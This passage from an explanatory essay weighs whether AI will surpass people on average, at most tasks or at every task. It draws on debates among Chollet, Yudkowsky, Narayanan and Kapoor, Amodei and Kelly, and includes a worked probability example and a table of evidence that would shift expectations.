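His main evidence that the amount can be small is AlphaGo Zero, which didn't need the centuries of human games from which people learn Go. He sees no sharp line between Go and the more general problems that people solve. He may be right, but the practical difference is large, because an AI can't learn to run a hospital by playing against itself.

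Chollet's argument about geniuses comes closest to treating the human record as a limit on AI. He said that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and gain extraordinary power, but they don't. The modest correlations between general ability and job performance seem to support him.

Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Nobody would conclude from watching the cleverest chimpanzees that no animal could build a rocket. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show how much an AI would gain from being cleverer. As Chollet would point out, people's advantage over chimpanzees also depends on thousands of years of accumulated culture.

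Neither man appears to have moved towards the other. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI that Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes as a summary of their view. In a later post, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes almost no difference. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes this post. Presumably Chollet means the ratio of skill gained to experience used. If so, there may well be an upper bound, but people could still be far below it, as they were in Go.

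### Better at a task, but not yet in use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists often taken for AI sceptics, don't rely on any limit to AI's abilities. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly.

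They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Delays can happen at any stage. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product built on it is useful.

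AI could surpass people at most tasks even if it spreads slowly. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a program that was better than its staff from the first day. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that AI could affect society gradually at first and still be unlike any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor do make two predictions about ability itself. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers counts somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, since donating costs the giver money. But many donors are glad to have given, so the experiment isn't a clear test.

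These predictions compare AI with people who have good tools, possibly including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard tools as part of human ability, so better AI may also improve the human performance it is compared with. If a forecaster with an AI does as well as the AI alone, Narayanan and Kapoor would not say that AI had surpassed people, but someone deciding whether to employ the forecaster might well say that it had.

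In May 2026, they restated their argument about jobs without changing it. The next day, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing with three colleagues, they pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google hadn't released the code. But they acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

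### Better on average, at most tasks, or at every task

"Surpass people across tasks" can mean at least three things. Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on each of five hospital tasks, and three imaginary AI systems score as follows:

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Forecasting arrivals | 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Planning rotas | 50 | 70 | 65 |
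| Calming angry relatives | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Finding a vein | 50 | 0 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 56 | 65 |
| Tasks on which it beats the person | 2 | 4 | 5 |

System A is better than people on average but worse at most of the tasks. System B is better than people at four of the five tasks, but it can't find a vein, which pulls its average below theirs. Only System C is better at every task, although its average is lower than A's. A hospital could still get the most from System B by using it for those four tasks and employing someone for the fifth.

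Much of the argument is between people making different claims. Amodei and Kelly, for example, could both be right. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in "most relevant fields". Alexander Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned late in 2026 that AI could soon vastly outperform the best people in nearly every field. Kelly denies the stronger claim that any single AI will do everything better than people. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical activity, though different machines beat people at many of them.

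Kelly's comparison may not apply so well to software. A crane that could also cut hair would be very expensive, but a company can combine many specialised programs in one interface and sell them as a single system.

The claim about every task is much harder to satisfy than the others. Suppose that for each of 50 tasks there is a 95 per cent chance that AI will surpass people by some date. On average it would surpass them at 47 or 48, so it would almost certainly be better at most. But if the tasks are independent, the chance that it surpasses people at all 50 is only

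0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or about 8 per cent.

The tasks are probably not independent. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and one new training method could help with all of them. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that such a method works, which would give each task a 99 per cent chance. If it fails, each task has a 59 per cent chance. The overall chance for any one task is still 95 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. But the chance for all 50 is now

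0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54.

A common cause has raised the chance that AI surpasses people at all 50 tasks from 8 per cent to 54, without making any single task easier. But that chance cannot exceed the chance for the hardest task. If one of the tasks is comforting a dying patient in person, and AI has a 20 per cent chance of doing that better than people, the chance for the whole set is at most 20 per cent.

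A single remaining task can also matter a lot at work. Amodei expects that while AI is better than people at only 90 per cent of a job, workers will concentrate on the other 10 per cent and become more productive. If AI did its share instantly, a worker could get through ten times as much. He doesn't think this will last, because he expects AI to eventually become good and cheap enough to do the rest. In a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson quoted in 2026, Chollet said AI could not yet fully perform, without supervision, any job that existed in 2022.

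### Evidence that should change someone's mind

Someone unsure whether AI will surpass people at most tasks could watch for results like these:

| If this happened | AI surpassing people at most tasks would be | Because |
|---|---|---|
| An AI learned an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of working with the staff | More likely | It would need little data from each domain |
| One model kept learning new domains without getting worse at old ones | More likely | Developers could combine the skills |
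| An assistant handled strangers' bills, bookings and complaints without special preparation | More likely | These tasks are varied, and much of the information is missing at the start |
| AI kept improving at programming but stopped improving at work with slow feedback | Less likely | Separate training would depend on cheap practice |
| Skilled people using AI kept doing better than AI alone, in many fields | Less likely | People would still be contributing something that AI lacked |
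| Much better models made laboratory research only slightly faster | Less likely for research | Waiting would matter more than thinking, as Kelly expects |

A general-purpose assistant may be a particularly useful test. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would apparently change his assessment significantly if such an assistant worked straight away in 2025 or 2026. The best agent tested on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 fully completed about a fifth of the tasks, which suggests that such assistants were not yet reliable.

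Other news should matter less than it often does. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. If mathematicians confirm a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by a person working with Claude, it will be a great mathematical achievement, but a hospital will still have to test whether Claude can plan a rota.
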